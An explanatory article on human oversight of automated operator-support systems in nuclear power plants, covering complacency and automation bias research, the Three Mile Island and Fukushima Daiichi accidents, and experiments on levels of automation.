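# Human oversight of automated operator-support systems in nuclear power plants

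## Operators, automated aids and the ways reliance goes wrong

A small crew of licensed operators runs a nuclear power plant around the clock from a control room. Much of what they see has already passed through software that sorts alarms, displays procedures, compares sensors with one another, suggests causes for a disturbance or estimates how long a pump will last. These programs are called operator-support systems. They inform, advise or act for the operators, who stay responsible for the plant. Overseeing such a system means following what it does, judging whether it is right, and stepping in when it is wrong. The subject belongs to human factors, the discipline that fits equipment and work to people's abilities and limits. Much of the evidence comes from aviation, and it is often hard to tell how far those results apply to reactors.

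### The crew and its automatic equipment

Crews differ between countries and plants. In a typical American plant, a shift manager has overall responsibility, a control-room supervisor directs the work, and two reactor operators handle the controls. One operator works mostly on the reactor side and the other on the steam and turbine side. An engineer called the shift technical advisor gives independent advice when something goes wrong, and field operators elsewhere in the plant work valves and read local gauges on request. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American regulator, examines and licenses the supervisors and the reactor operators.

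Written procedures govern nearly everything a control-room crew does, from start-up to the response to a single alarm. In an emergency, the supervisor reads a step aloud, an operator checks the instrument or works the control and reports back, and the supervisor confirms the report before going on. The process is deliberately slow because each exchange gives a second person the chance to catch a mistake.

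Some of the plant's equipment acts automatically. The reactor protection system compares measurements such as pressure, temperature and neutron level with fixed limits, on several parallel channels. When enough channels cross a limit, the control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds, which operators call a trip. Other circuits start emergency cooling pumps. These responses are automatic because people could not act quickly enough. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) used the pressurised water reactor as her example of a process that can fail within a few seconds. She thought such failures required a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost, and that the process should not be built if engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

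Operator-support systems work on a longer timescale and under supervision. One program may only show a message about a likely leak, while another may carry out a whole sequence of procedure steps once an operator presses a key. The key press puts a human in the loop, meaning that a person must decide or consent before an automated recommendation affects the plant. Engineers use "control loop" to mean all the functions, human and automatic, that directly influence the plant's state in real time. This loop includes the protection system but not an advisory display, although an operator may act on the display's advice. Ordinary controllers, which continuously hold a water level or a pressure steady, fall between these cases. They don't need consent for each adjustment, but the crew must still supervise them.

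Software will probably take over more of the work in new plants. In its *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026), the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional association, describes small reactors that may use high levels of automation and artificial intelligence to cut staff, with many reactors under one control centre. In the society's view, even a plant that can run fully automatically will depend on people to diagnose problems and manage a safe shutdown when something happens that its designers did not foresee.

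### Four stages of automation

Calling an aid "automated" does not specify which part of the work it does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions, modelled on the stages by which a person processes information, and most later research uses its vocabulary. Information acquisition is detecting and registering data. Information analysis is summarising the data and making inferences and predictions from them. Decision selection is choosing among options, and action implementation is carrying out the choice.

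An aid for finding leaks could stop at any of these stages. It could only gather the relevant radiation and flow readings on one screen, or it could go on to infer that a leak is likely, select the procedure for it, or close the valves. Each stage can also have its own level of automation. Prinzel (2002), in *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations*, reviews the model alongside an older ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank. At the lowest level of that scale, the human does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer proposes an option, carries out an action if the human approves, or carries it out unless the human objects. At the highest level, it acts alone. The term "degree of automation" covers both how many stages are automated and how much authority the automation has at each.

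Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens meant the model as a design tool. They argued that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so a designer should first ask how each proposed level of automation would affect the operator's workload, awareness and skill, and then ask how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. By that reasoning, a designer can automate data gathering and analysis quite far but should be more cautious about automating decisions with dangerous outcomes. The same reasoning underlies the routine-failure trade-off, the prediction that more automation improves normal performance but worsens performance when the automation fails.

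Some researchers doubt that the stages describe real operators. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, agree with a fellow critic that models built on human information processing may not capture behaviour in complex systems, and that this leaves a frustrating gap between prediction and observation. The gap could arise because operators don't always follow the stages in order. For example, an operator who opens a valve a little to find out whether a level responds is acting in order to gather information. The model still describes well what an aid does, but it is weaker as a theory of what happens in the operator's head.

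### Telling the failures apart

Reliance on an aid can go wrong in several ways that accident reports tend not to distinguish. A hypothetical leak shows how they differ. In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core flows through thousands of thin tubes inside a steam generator and boils the clean water around them. Suppose a tube in generator A cracks and slightly radioactive reactor water leaks into the steam side. Radiation rises on the steam line from A, and the pumps that top up the reactor's water work a little harder. The crew has an aid that monitors these signals and, when it detects a leak, displays the generator's name and the procedure to use.

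Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, so that its failures go unnoticed. For example, one of the aid's inputs might freeze without any message appearing. An operator who should read the radiation monitors every hour, but reads them less often since the aid was installed, is complacent. Automation bias means using an aid's output in place of one's own search for evidence. In the same situation, a second operator might notice the pumps working harder and wonder about a leak, but drop the matter because the aid shows no message. This operator was attentive, but relied on the aid to answer a question that the instruments could have settled. In the subtitle of *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka asks whether such software is a decision aid or a decision maker.

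Overreliance on an aid can lead to two kinds of error. The crew makes an omission error if nobody starts the leak procedure because the aid gave no prompt. It makes a commission error if it follows wrong advice despite contradictory evidence, for example by isolating generator B because the aid named it, while the radiation monitor on A is climbing. Diagnostic aids make commission errors in particular more likely because they give the crew a specific diagnosis to act on.

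The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of noticing a failure and taking over after a period in which automation did the work. For example, an automatic controller that has fed water to the steam generators for weeks may drop out in the middle of the leak, and the operator then has to feed them by hand with no recent feel for how the levels respond. That operator may be fully alert and properly sceptical of the automation, but still lack practice and a sense of what happened over the last hour. Some researchers use the phrase more widely, including Kaber and Endsley, cited in *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency. They use it to cover missed changes, over-trust, lost awareness and decayed skill. The narrower use is more helpful to a designer, because the remedy for lost practice differs from the remedy for misplaced trust.

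Situation awareness is knowing the plant's present state, what it means and where it is heading. The engineer Mica Endsley called these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. In the example, an operator perceives that radiation is rising on line A, comprehends that reactor water is entering the steam generator on that line, and projects that the generator will eventually overfill and release steam to the outside air unless the crew lowers the reactor's pressure. A crew can lose awareness at any level, with or without an aid.

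Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the aid is in the current situation. If the leak detector works well at steady full power but poorly while power is changing, a well-calibrated operator relies on it at steady full power and reads the instruments during changes. People rely on aids both too little and too much. In experiments by Victor Riley that Gawron describes, students could hand a simple classification task to an automatic system, but only 35% did so under normal conditions and 50% under heavy workload. When Riley repeated the work with pilots, a third of them kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

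### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge's 1983 paper remains the starting point for most discussion of these problems. She criticised designers who regard operators as unreliable and therefore try to remove them. Designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave operators with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary set for which they have often provided little support. Bainbridge divided these tasks into monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, and argued that automation makes people worse at both.

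Operators need manual skill to take over from an automatic controller. Experienced process operators bring a plant to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshoot and make it oscillate around the target. The difference lies in fine timing, which deteriorates without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner. Something is probably wrong with the process when the operator takes over, so he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

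Diagnosis suffers in a similar way. People retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they build a working understanding of a plant by acting on it and seeing the results, which classroom instruction does not replace. Bainbridge suspected that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who must suddenly take over from automation has had no such time.

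Vigilance experiments going back to Norman Mackworth's in 1950 found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens. This makes it hard for operators to monitor an automated system, so plants use alarms, but someone must then notice when the alarm system fails. Making the operator write a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes decisions faster and on more data than a person could, the operator cannot check in real time that it is making them correctly, and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

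Automatic control can also hide signs of a fault. In the leaking steam generator, the feedwater controller for generator A compensates for the extra inflow by supplying less water, so the displayed level stays normal. Bainbridge described the general problem. Automatic control counteracts the changes a fault causes, which can hide the trend from operators until it is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to monitor the variables they regulate for unusual movement and to make their own failures obvious.

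She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that idea was laughable, practise on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training had to teach general strategies for solving problems. Procedures never cover every possibility, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies that irony to her own profession. Human-factors specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability to be suppressed through training, procedures and automation, although few of those measures would work if people did not adapt them to circumstances.

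Bainbridge argued mainly from other people's studies of process control, which leaves open the size of the effects she described. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had volunteers alternate ten-minute periods of manual and automated work on a simple flight simulation, and found no significant loss of performance when the volunteers returned to manual control. But Bainbridge's argument concerns months and years of disuse, which a laboratory session cannot reproduce. American crews must return to a simulator regularly to keep their licences, which is roughly what she recommended.

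### The monitoring experiment

The 1992 report also describes the experiment that established complacency as a laboratory finding. Twenty-four adults did two tasks by hand on a computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and kept two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps. An automatic monitor did most of a third task, which was to watch four gauges for a pointer that drifted off centre. Sixteen drifts occurred in each ten-minute block. Normally a red light came on and the computer corrected the drift within four seconds. When the monitor failed, a green light stayed on, and the subject had ten seconds to notice the drift and press a key.

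Parasuraman and colleagues warned the subjects that the monitor was not completely reliable and told them to supervise it while focusing on the other two tasks. For one group, the monitor's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 drifts (87.5%) for half of that group and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group, reliability switched between those two values every ten minutes. Each subject completed twelve blocks over four sessions, and the experimenters turned the monitor off for the last two.

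The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven later blocks. People with the changeable monitor soon caught more than 80% of the drifts that it missed, while detection among people with the constant monitor stayed low. When the monitor stopped working entirely, the constant group improved but never caught up with the other group. The experimenters were surprised that the number of drifts a constant monitor missed made no significant difference. People who had to catch seven missed drifts in every block did no better than people who had to catch two. The proposed explanation was that people form an early impression of a device that behaves the same way every time, and then stop testing that impression.

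The journal paper *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) adds a second experiment to this work, for a total of 40 subjects. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently and the monitor's reliability had no effect. So the lapse depends on competing work. This matters for control rooms because operators have a great deal of competing work during a disturbance and almost none during a quiet night.

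The experimental conditions were still very different from those at a reactor. The subjects had ten minutes of practice, worked alone and had nothing at stake, and the monitor failed at least several times an hour, whereas an aid in a power plant may fail once in years. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could limit performance even when automation is between 99% and 100% reliable, but this extrapolates from a monitor that missed one drift in eight. The result also doesn't justify making aids erratic on purpose. Bainbridge had already considered artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators awake, and rejected the idea because they would stop trusting the system.

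Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias also affected experts and novices, whether they worked alone or in teams, and training or instructions did not prevent it. They treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people distribute attention when an aid is present. The finding about teams is a particular concern for nuclear plants, where crews rely on one operator to catch what another has missed.

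### How often an operator should check

None of this settles how much checking is enough. Constant checking would defeat the purpose of the aid and take attention from other work. A small calculation gives the shape of an answer. Let each check cost *c*, in time and attention, and let the operator check every *T* hours. Checking then costs *c*/*T* per hour. Failures of the aid arrive at a rate *r* per hour, and each does damage worth *k* for every hour that it stays undetected. A failure falls on average halfway between two checks and lasts *T*/2 hours, so undetected failures cost *rkT*/2 per hour. The total is

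cost per hour = *c*/*T* + *rkT*/2,

and it is lowest when the two terms are equal, at

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rk*)).

With *c* = 1, *r* = 0.001 (one failure per thousand hours) and *k* = 20, the best interval between checks is 10 hours, at a total cost of 0.2 per hour. If the aid is replaced with one that fails a tenth as often, the best interval rises to about 32 hours and the cost falls to about 0.06. An operator who keeps checking the better aid every 10 hours raises the cost to 0.11, almost twice what is necessary. Checking less is therefore not complacent in itself, but an operator who checks the old aid only every 32 hours is complacent, and the cost rises to about 0.35.

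With the better aid, each failure goes undetected for an average of 16 hours, up from 5. The total time with an undetected fault still falls by about two thirds because failures are much rarer, but anyone who investigates a failure will find that the crew had not looked at the aid for more than a day.

But if an undetected failure does a hundred times as much damage, the best interval shrinks to a tenth, or one hour with the old aid. The formula also assumes that every check finds the fault, that damage grows steadily with time, and that the operator knows *r*. The last assumption is the weakest in practice. If the aid fails once in 10,000 hours, an operator on twelve-hour shifts would see a failure about once in 830 shifts, and could work for years without the experience needed to judge the rate.

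### The dispute over the word

The calculation bears on an objection Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised in 2000, that a missed failure does not show that anyone was complacent. They argued that even someone who monitors several things perfectly must look away from each of them some of the time, and will miss whatever happens then. To establish complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often. The 1993 experiment recorded detections, but not how often subjects looked at the gauges. The experimenters had told them to focus elsewhere. To be sure of catching every ten-second drift, subjects would have had to look at the gauges about sixty times in each block, even though some blocks had only two failures.

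That criticism has force, but the design of the experiment partly answers it. The group with the changeable monitor had the same screen, instructions and ten seconds, and caught most of the failures. Its monitor missed an average of four and a half drifts per block, while the constantly poor monitor missed seven. By the logic of the checking formula, the people with the constantly poor monitor had more reason to look, yet they caught fewer. That pattern is hard to justify, whatever the ideal rate of looking was.

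Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further in 2004 and questioned whether "complacency" explains anything. They called it a folk model, meaning a familiar word used in place of an explanation. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, quoted by Gawron, defines complacency as self-satisfaction that can make people less vigilant because they assume, without justification, that all is well with the system. This definition illustrates the objection, because self-satisfaction is no easier to observe than complacency, and an assumption usually turns out to be unjustified only after the accident. On this view, an investigator who writes "complacency" blames the operator for failing to notice something without explaining why it happened. Prinzel, who takes the concept seriously, lends the critics some support by describing complacency as a natural result of automation that mostly works as advertised.

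In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of trust in automation, situation awareness and mental workload, all of which Dekker and his co-authors had criticised on the same grounds. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, separately from whether the person succeeds at the task. They also argued that a concept that predicts failures is more than a label applied afterwards.

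The evidence for complacency on that test is mixed. Gawron describes a questionnaire that rates a person's potential for complacency, and a 2001 experiment in which 40 students took it and then did tasks much like those of 1993. Students with high scores were worse at monitoring the automation, but they were also worse at tracking, which they did by hand. Complacency scores also correlated at 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs, so the complacency questionnaire may be identifying people who are inattentive in general. Incident reports also point to other causes. Jones and Endsley classified 143 aviation incidents and found that failure to monitor was the major problem, most often because of distraction by another task, which they classified separately from over-reliance on automation.

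If complacency means checking an aid less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, then Moray and Inagaki's main point holds: judging an operator complacent requires a standard of adequate checking that someone could have stated before the failure, and a record of how often the operator looked. A simulator study can provide both. After a real event in a plant, investigators may have neither a log of where the crew was looking nor a good estimate of how often the aid fails, and a finding of complacency is then mostly a guess.

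## Three Mile Island and Fukushima: operators misled about automatic equipment

Official inquiries reconstructed the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 almost minute by minute, so it is fairly clear what the crews looked at, what they concluded and what the equipment was actually doing. This makes the two accidents more useful than most for studying complacency. Neither crew relied on fault-diagnosis software. Automatic valves, pumps and relays misled them, and the difficulty in both control rooms was finding out what this equipment had done.

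### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, was a pressurised water reactor, in which high pressure keeps very hot water from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser holds the pressure steady with a cushion of steam above a pool of water. A relief valve on top of the tank opened automatically when the pressure rose too far and was supposed to close once the pressure fell. If the relief valve leaked, operators could shut a second valve in the same line, the block valve.

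Just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied the steam generators with water stopped. The turbine shut down, pressure in the reactor rose, the relief valve opened and, eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor tripped. So far everything had worked as designed. At thirteen seconds the pressure was low enough for the relief valve to close. The control system cut the electric power that held the valve open, but the valve stuck and did not close.

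A lamp on the control panel indicated that power to the valve was off. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the main official inquiry, found that the lamp showed only that the signal to close had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. No instrument showed them the valve's position directly. The plant had added the lamp after the valve stuck open during start-up, but the lamp did not reveal the same fault during the accident.

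The crew had other evidence. Hot water escaping through the valve heated the drain pipe behind it. One emergency procedure gave 200°F (93°C) in that pipe as the sign of an open relief valve, and another called for closing the block valve at 130°F. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, knew the pipe was hot. He later recalled readings of about 230°F, although the recorded data reached 285°F. But a slight leak had kept the pipe at around 198°F before the accident, and sometimes just over 200°F. Zewe thought the extra heat was left over from the valve's normal opening. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, but the crew still did not realize the valve was open.

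The operators also misread the backup supply to the steam generators. Three emergency pumps started automatically, and an operator noted within fourteen seconds that they were running. But a valve on each of the two lines was closed, possibly since a test two days earlier, so no water reached the steam generators. Two lamps indicated that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The crew took eight minutes to discover the closed valves and open them.

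### Cutting back the emergency cooling

Two minutes into the accident, as the reactor's pressure dropped sharply, the high-pressure injection pumps started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. This was the right response to a leak. About two and a half minutes later, an operator, Edward Frederick, stopped one pump and cut the other back to less than 100 gallons a minute.

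Frederick was going by the water level in the pressurizer, which was rising fast. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, no instrument showed how much water was in the core, so operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer. Normally that works, because the only steam in the system is the cushion at the top of that tank, and a high level there means everything below is full. This method fails when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer. Pressure fell until, five and a half minutes into the accident, water in the rest of the system began to boil. The steam pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, so the level there kept rising while the reactor lost water.

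The operators' training made the mistake more likely. Instructors had taught them never to let the system "go solid", meaning fill completely with water, because pressure is hard to control without the steam cushion. With the level near the top, they cut the injection and began draining water. They should have recognized that the reactor was leaking water, because pressure was falling at a constant temperature after the injection pumps had started. George Kunder, an engineer who arrived at 4:45, said he had never seen a high pressurizer level together with low pressure.

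The crew closed the block valve at 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened. Witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was, and Frederick testified at one point that the crew could not think of anything else to try. The operators did not restore high-pressure injection for almost another hour. By then the upper part of the core had been uncovered, and the metal cladding had failed on around 90% of the fuel rods. The President's Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the relief valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the injection.

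A relief valve had already stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the injection too. Nothing serious followed, because the reactor was at only 9% power and they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility also identified the danger, but nobody passed the warning on to the plants.

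The President's Commission thought the fundamental causes of the accident were deficient training, inadequate procedures and a control room whose designers had never systematically checked how well it would work in a serious accident. Some investigators blamed operator error, and the Commission agreed that the operators could have prevented the accident by leaving the emergency cooling on. In the control room, more than 100 alarms went off early on, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and Craig Faust, one of the operators, said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel.

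### What changed after 1979

In the NRC's response to Three Mile Island, *Task I.D* aimed to help operators prevent accidents or cope with them by giving them better information. Plants had to review their control-room designs for the kind of defect found at Three Mile Island, and the NRC staff recommended extending these reviews to the equipment for shutting down the reactor from outside the control room.

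Emergency procedures changed more fundamentally, from event-based to symptom-based. To use an event-based procedure, operators must first diagnose the event, such as a leak or a broken steam pipe, so it was little help to a crew that did not know it had a leak. A symptom-based procedure (also called state-based or function-oriented) starts from readings such as pressure, temperature and water level, and directs the crew to restore any safety function that is impaired. For example, it can require operators to keep injecting water for as long as temperature and pressure show that the reactor's water is close to boiling, regardless of the pressurizer level or the cause.

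The third change was an early computerised operator-support system, the safety parameter display system. Its purpose is to gather the few measurements that matter most for safety into one place, so that an operator need not assemble them from a wall of instruments while alarms are sounding. In its review guidance, the NRC (1984) required a concise, continuous display, convenient to the operators, from which they could readily and reliably assess the safety of the plant. The International Electrotechnical Commission, or IEC (1988), published design criteria for such displays, which are still in force for older control rooms. They list the main functions to be covered:

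- control of the nuclear reaction
- cooling of the core and removal of its heat
- integrity of the reactor's cooling system
- control of radioactivity
- integrity of the containment

The NRC wanted plants to coordinate the display with the control-room review and the new procedures, which makes sense because a procedure that starts from symptoms only works if the crew can see them. The NRC's current guidelines for reviewing control rooms still cover the display, and they now also include sections on automation and computer-based procedures.

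Such a display could have shown the crew at Three Mile Island the low pressure and boiling conditions. However, it needs electricity, and it shows only the state of the plant, so the crew must still work out what automatic equipment has done to produce that state.

### The isolation condenser at Fukushima

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had two isolation condensers, A and B, which cooled the reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor passed through tubes in a large tank of water, condensed and drained back, while the water in the tank slowly boiled off to the outside air. Each condenser had four motor-driven valves. In normal use three stayed open, and the crew started and stopped the condenser with the fourth, on the return line.

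Both systems started automatically at 14:52 on 11 March 2011, six minutes after the earthquake. The Japanese government's investigation committee described what followed in *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of its interim report. (TEPCO ran the plant.) The crew stopped both systems at 15:03 because the reactor was cooling faster than the permitted 55°C an hour. They then left B off and controlled the pressure by repeatedly opening and closing A's return valve. Flooding from the tsunami knocked out the power at about 15:37. The committee inferred from the pressure record that the valve was closed at that moment, but the operators could not remember whether it was.

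The loss of power also triggered an automatic signal to close the condensers' valves. Each condenser had a circuit that detected a broken pipe by comparing the pressure on the outer and inner sides of a bend, since steam rushing towards a break increases the difference. When the outer pressure exceeded three times the inner, the circuit lost its current and relays signalled all four valves to close so that radioactive steam could not escape. The designers had made the circuit fail-safe, so a loss of power would also close the valves. When the flood cut off the direct current from the batteries, the relays therefore responded as if a pipe had broken. Closing the valves is a safe response to a leak, but here it shut off the core's cooling.

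Investigators still disagree about how far the valves closed. Each valve needed 20 to 30 seconds of power to shut. The valves inside the containment ran on alternating current, and those outside ran on direct current. The government committee thought the inner valves on A had stopped partway, leaving only a small opening. A separate commission set up by Japan's parliament objected that this would require alternating current to have outlasted direct current, which it said could not have happened. *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, found the sequence possible but hard to confirm. It concluded that the outer valves on both systems had closed and that the inner valves on B had stayed open, but could not determine the state of the inner valves on A.

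There is better evidence that the condenser did little after the tsunami. Seven months later, the tank for condenser A was still about 65% full, compared with the normal 80%, although nobody had refilled it. The Science Council of Japan (2017) also estimated that the valves had almost completely closed. But it named TEPCO's lack of preparation for a long loss of all power as the main reason the condenser was lost.

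### What the crew and the emergency centre believed

At first the lamps that showed valve positions were dark, and the operators read their emergency procedures by flashlight. Both the symptom-based and event-based procedures relied on working instruments and controls, and nobody thought of the fail-safe logic.

At 16:42 a water-level gauge for Unit 1 became readable again, and the operators wrote its readings on the panel beside it. The level fell by 60 centimetres in fourteen minutes and then dropped below the gauge's range. A working condenser should have prevented this, so the crew began to suspect it had stopped and got a diesel fire pump ready as another source of water. Operators set out to read the level in the condenser's tank, but turned back at the reactor building at about 17:50 because the radiation exceeded the range of their meter.

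A simpler check was to look for steam, which a working condenser blows out of two vents in the building's wall with a roar. But no one on the shift had ever operated the condenser before that day, and nobody thought of looking for the steam until after 18:18. When the operators did look, they were standing where they could not see the vents.

At 18:18 two green lamps came on, perhaps because some of the soaked batteries had dried. They showed that the return valve on A and a supply valve were closed. The crew might have closed the return valve itself, but it had not touched the supply valve, so the operators concluded that the fail-safe logic had probably acted. They opened both valves and saw a little steam above the building, which soon disappeared. Fearing that the tank was running dry and that the tubes might break, they closed the return valve again at 18:25. They reopened it at 21:30,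 after finding in the procedures that the tank could last for hours without refilling, but the condenser still did not work properly.

TEPCO acknowledged in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) that staff in the site's emergency centre, in another building, went on believing the condenser was working until about midnight, when they confirmed that pressure in the containment was abnormally high. By then more than eight hours had passed since the loss of power, and nearly six since the crew had found the closed valves.

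Several reports reinforced the belief that the condenser was running. At 16:44 a member of staff reported steam coming from it, without a photograph or other record. When operators opened the valves at 18:18, the centre heard that cooling had started, but its leaders never learned that the operators closed them at 18:25. The shift supervisor telephoned to say that there was little steam and perhaps too little water in the tank, but the man who took the call understood that the condenser was running and needed topping up. Later in the evening the reactor's water gauge wrongly showed a level above the fuel. Many of the centre's leaders also assumed that the condenser would keep working without power because it had no pumps.

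The control room may not have conveyed a consistent view either. The 10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), an independent inquiry, noted poor communication between the shift supervisor and the operator responsible for the reactor. The operators were inclined to think the condenser had stopped, but the centre did not receive this as the control room's general view.

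The effect of the misunderstanding is harder to determine. TEPCO calculated that the water had fallen to the top of the fuel by 17:46, half an hour before the crew found the closed valves. The government committee thought that closing the return valve at 18:25 made hardly any difference, because the condenser was barely working. But the emergency centre did not collect batteries that evening because it thought that Unit 1 had cooling. With the power gone, the crew needed 120 volts' worth of batteries to open the reactor's relief valves, and they had to open those valves before using the fire pump, which could deliver water only at about a tenth of the reactor's pressure. No water went in until about four the next morning, when it came from a fire engine.

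### Whether complacency fits

The backup feedwater error at Three Mile Island is the best example of complacency, if complacency means too little checking. An operator saw that the pumps had started but did not confirm that water was reaching the steam generators, although a visible lamp showed a closed valve. Even here the term is a stretch, because the lapse lasted eight minutes while a great many alarms were going off. The President's Commission found that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome.

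The crew over-relied on the lamp for the stuck relief valve and explained away evidence that it was wrong. They did check the temperature of the drain pipe but misinterpreted it, an easy mistake because the plant had been running with a leak that kept the pipe near the warning temperature. A sensor on the valve itself would have helped. Telling the operators to check more often would not have helped much, since they could have explained away each new reading in the same way.

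With the injection pumps, the operators made the opposite error, under-reliance, by overriding an automatic system that was working correctly. Frederick thought the pumps were adding too much water because he trusted the pressurizer level too much, having learned to rely on that instrument. The override therefore doesn't show that the operators distrusted automation in general. A general instruction to be more sceptical of automatic equipment might have helped with the relief valve, but it would not have helped with the pumps and could have made things worse.

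The crew at Fukushima did not know that the condenser's isolation valves had closed automatically, so they could not have trusted that action too much or too little. They looked for evidence, drew a sensible conclusion from the falling water level, and recognised the fail-safe closure once two lamps came back on. They lacked both data and a working knowledge of the condenser. When the government committee later asked TEPCO staff in general terms whether isolation valves close or stay open when power fails, they all said they thought the valves would close. People at the site knew this principle but did not think to apply it to the condenser. Displays that show automatic actions can supply the missing data, but only while they have power.

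The emergency centre can more plausibly be accused of over-reliance. At about 17:15 its engineers estimated that the water would reach the top of the fuel within an hour, which was unlikely if the condenser was working. TEPCO's accident plans had made the centre responsible for such technical assessments on the crew's behalf, which set a standard of adequate checking before the accident. The government committee did not accept the difficult conditions as an excuse for failing to meet it. Still, the centre was following six reactors at once, and its staff had trained on the assumption that a safety parameter display would give them plant data, including valve positions, but the display had also lost power. TEPCO blamed the failure on poor sharing of information and lack of preparation. This account is kinder than the committee's and comes from the company responsible, but the evidence seems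 to support both accounts. The centre had enough information to doubt that the condenser was working, but it was poorly organised to notice this.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an American industry body, concluded in *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi* (2012) that an emergency centre must track core cooling continuously and, when there is reason to doubt the information about it, act at once to make sure that some method of cooling is in place. At Unit 1, this would have meant looking for batteries for the relief valves by about 17:15, without waiting to find out which of the condenser's valves had closed. INPO also warned against using hindsight to imply that different actions would have prevented the accident altogether.

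## Experiments on levels of automation with simplified plants

The two accidents show how particular crews misread particular equipment, but not whether more automation would have left those crews better or worse prepared. Answering that requires a comparison in which only the automation changes. Nobody can run such a comparison on a working reactor, and licensed operators are hard to recruit, so much of the evidence comes from volunteers running simplified plants on a computer.

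Most of these experiments concern the routine-failure trade-off, in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. Researchers also call it the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the farther they fall. The usual explanation is that people lose situation awareness as they do less of the task. The shape of the trade-off matters to designers because, if performance after a failure held steady up to some degree of automation and only then dropped, they could automate up to that point without making failures harder to handle.

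### The 2014 meta-analysis

The main statistical support for the trade-off is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments from aviation, process control and other fields. Each experiment had to compare at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. Automating a later stage of the task counted as a higher degree.

The experiments used different measures, such as seconds to find a fault and accuracy of decisions, so the researchers could not average the results. They ranked the conditions within each experiment, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. Then they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if a measure rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

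With more automation, routine performance improved (average correlation +0.51, 16 experiments), but people performed worse when the automation failed and they had to work by hand (−0.34, nine experiments). Situation awareness also got worse (−0.29, 11 experiments), though this measure included errors that the researchers took as signs of lost awareness. People tended to rate their workload lower (−0.24, 12 experiments). The results for awareness and workload were close to the threshold of statistical significance. Two experiments instead found much higher workload with more automation, and two found better awareness.

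The researchers then looked at six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. The correlations were stronger in these experiments, at +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They concluded that drawbacks are most likely when an aid starts choosing what to do, because making the choice keeps a person aware of the situation. They also doubted that any medium level of automation is free of drawbacks. They advised keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a difficult takeover would be a serious concern.

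That boundary is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is an average of two numbers, and both experiments came from a group that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. Rank correlations also show only how consistently a measure moves in one direction, so an average of −0.34 could come from large or small losses.

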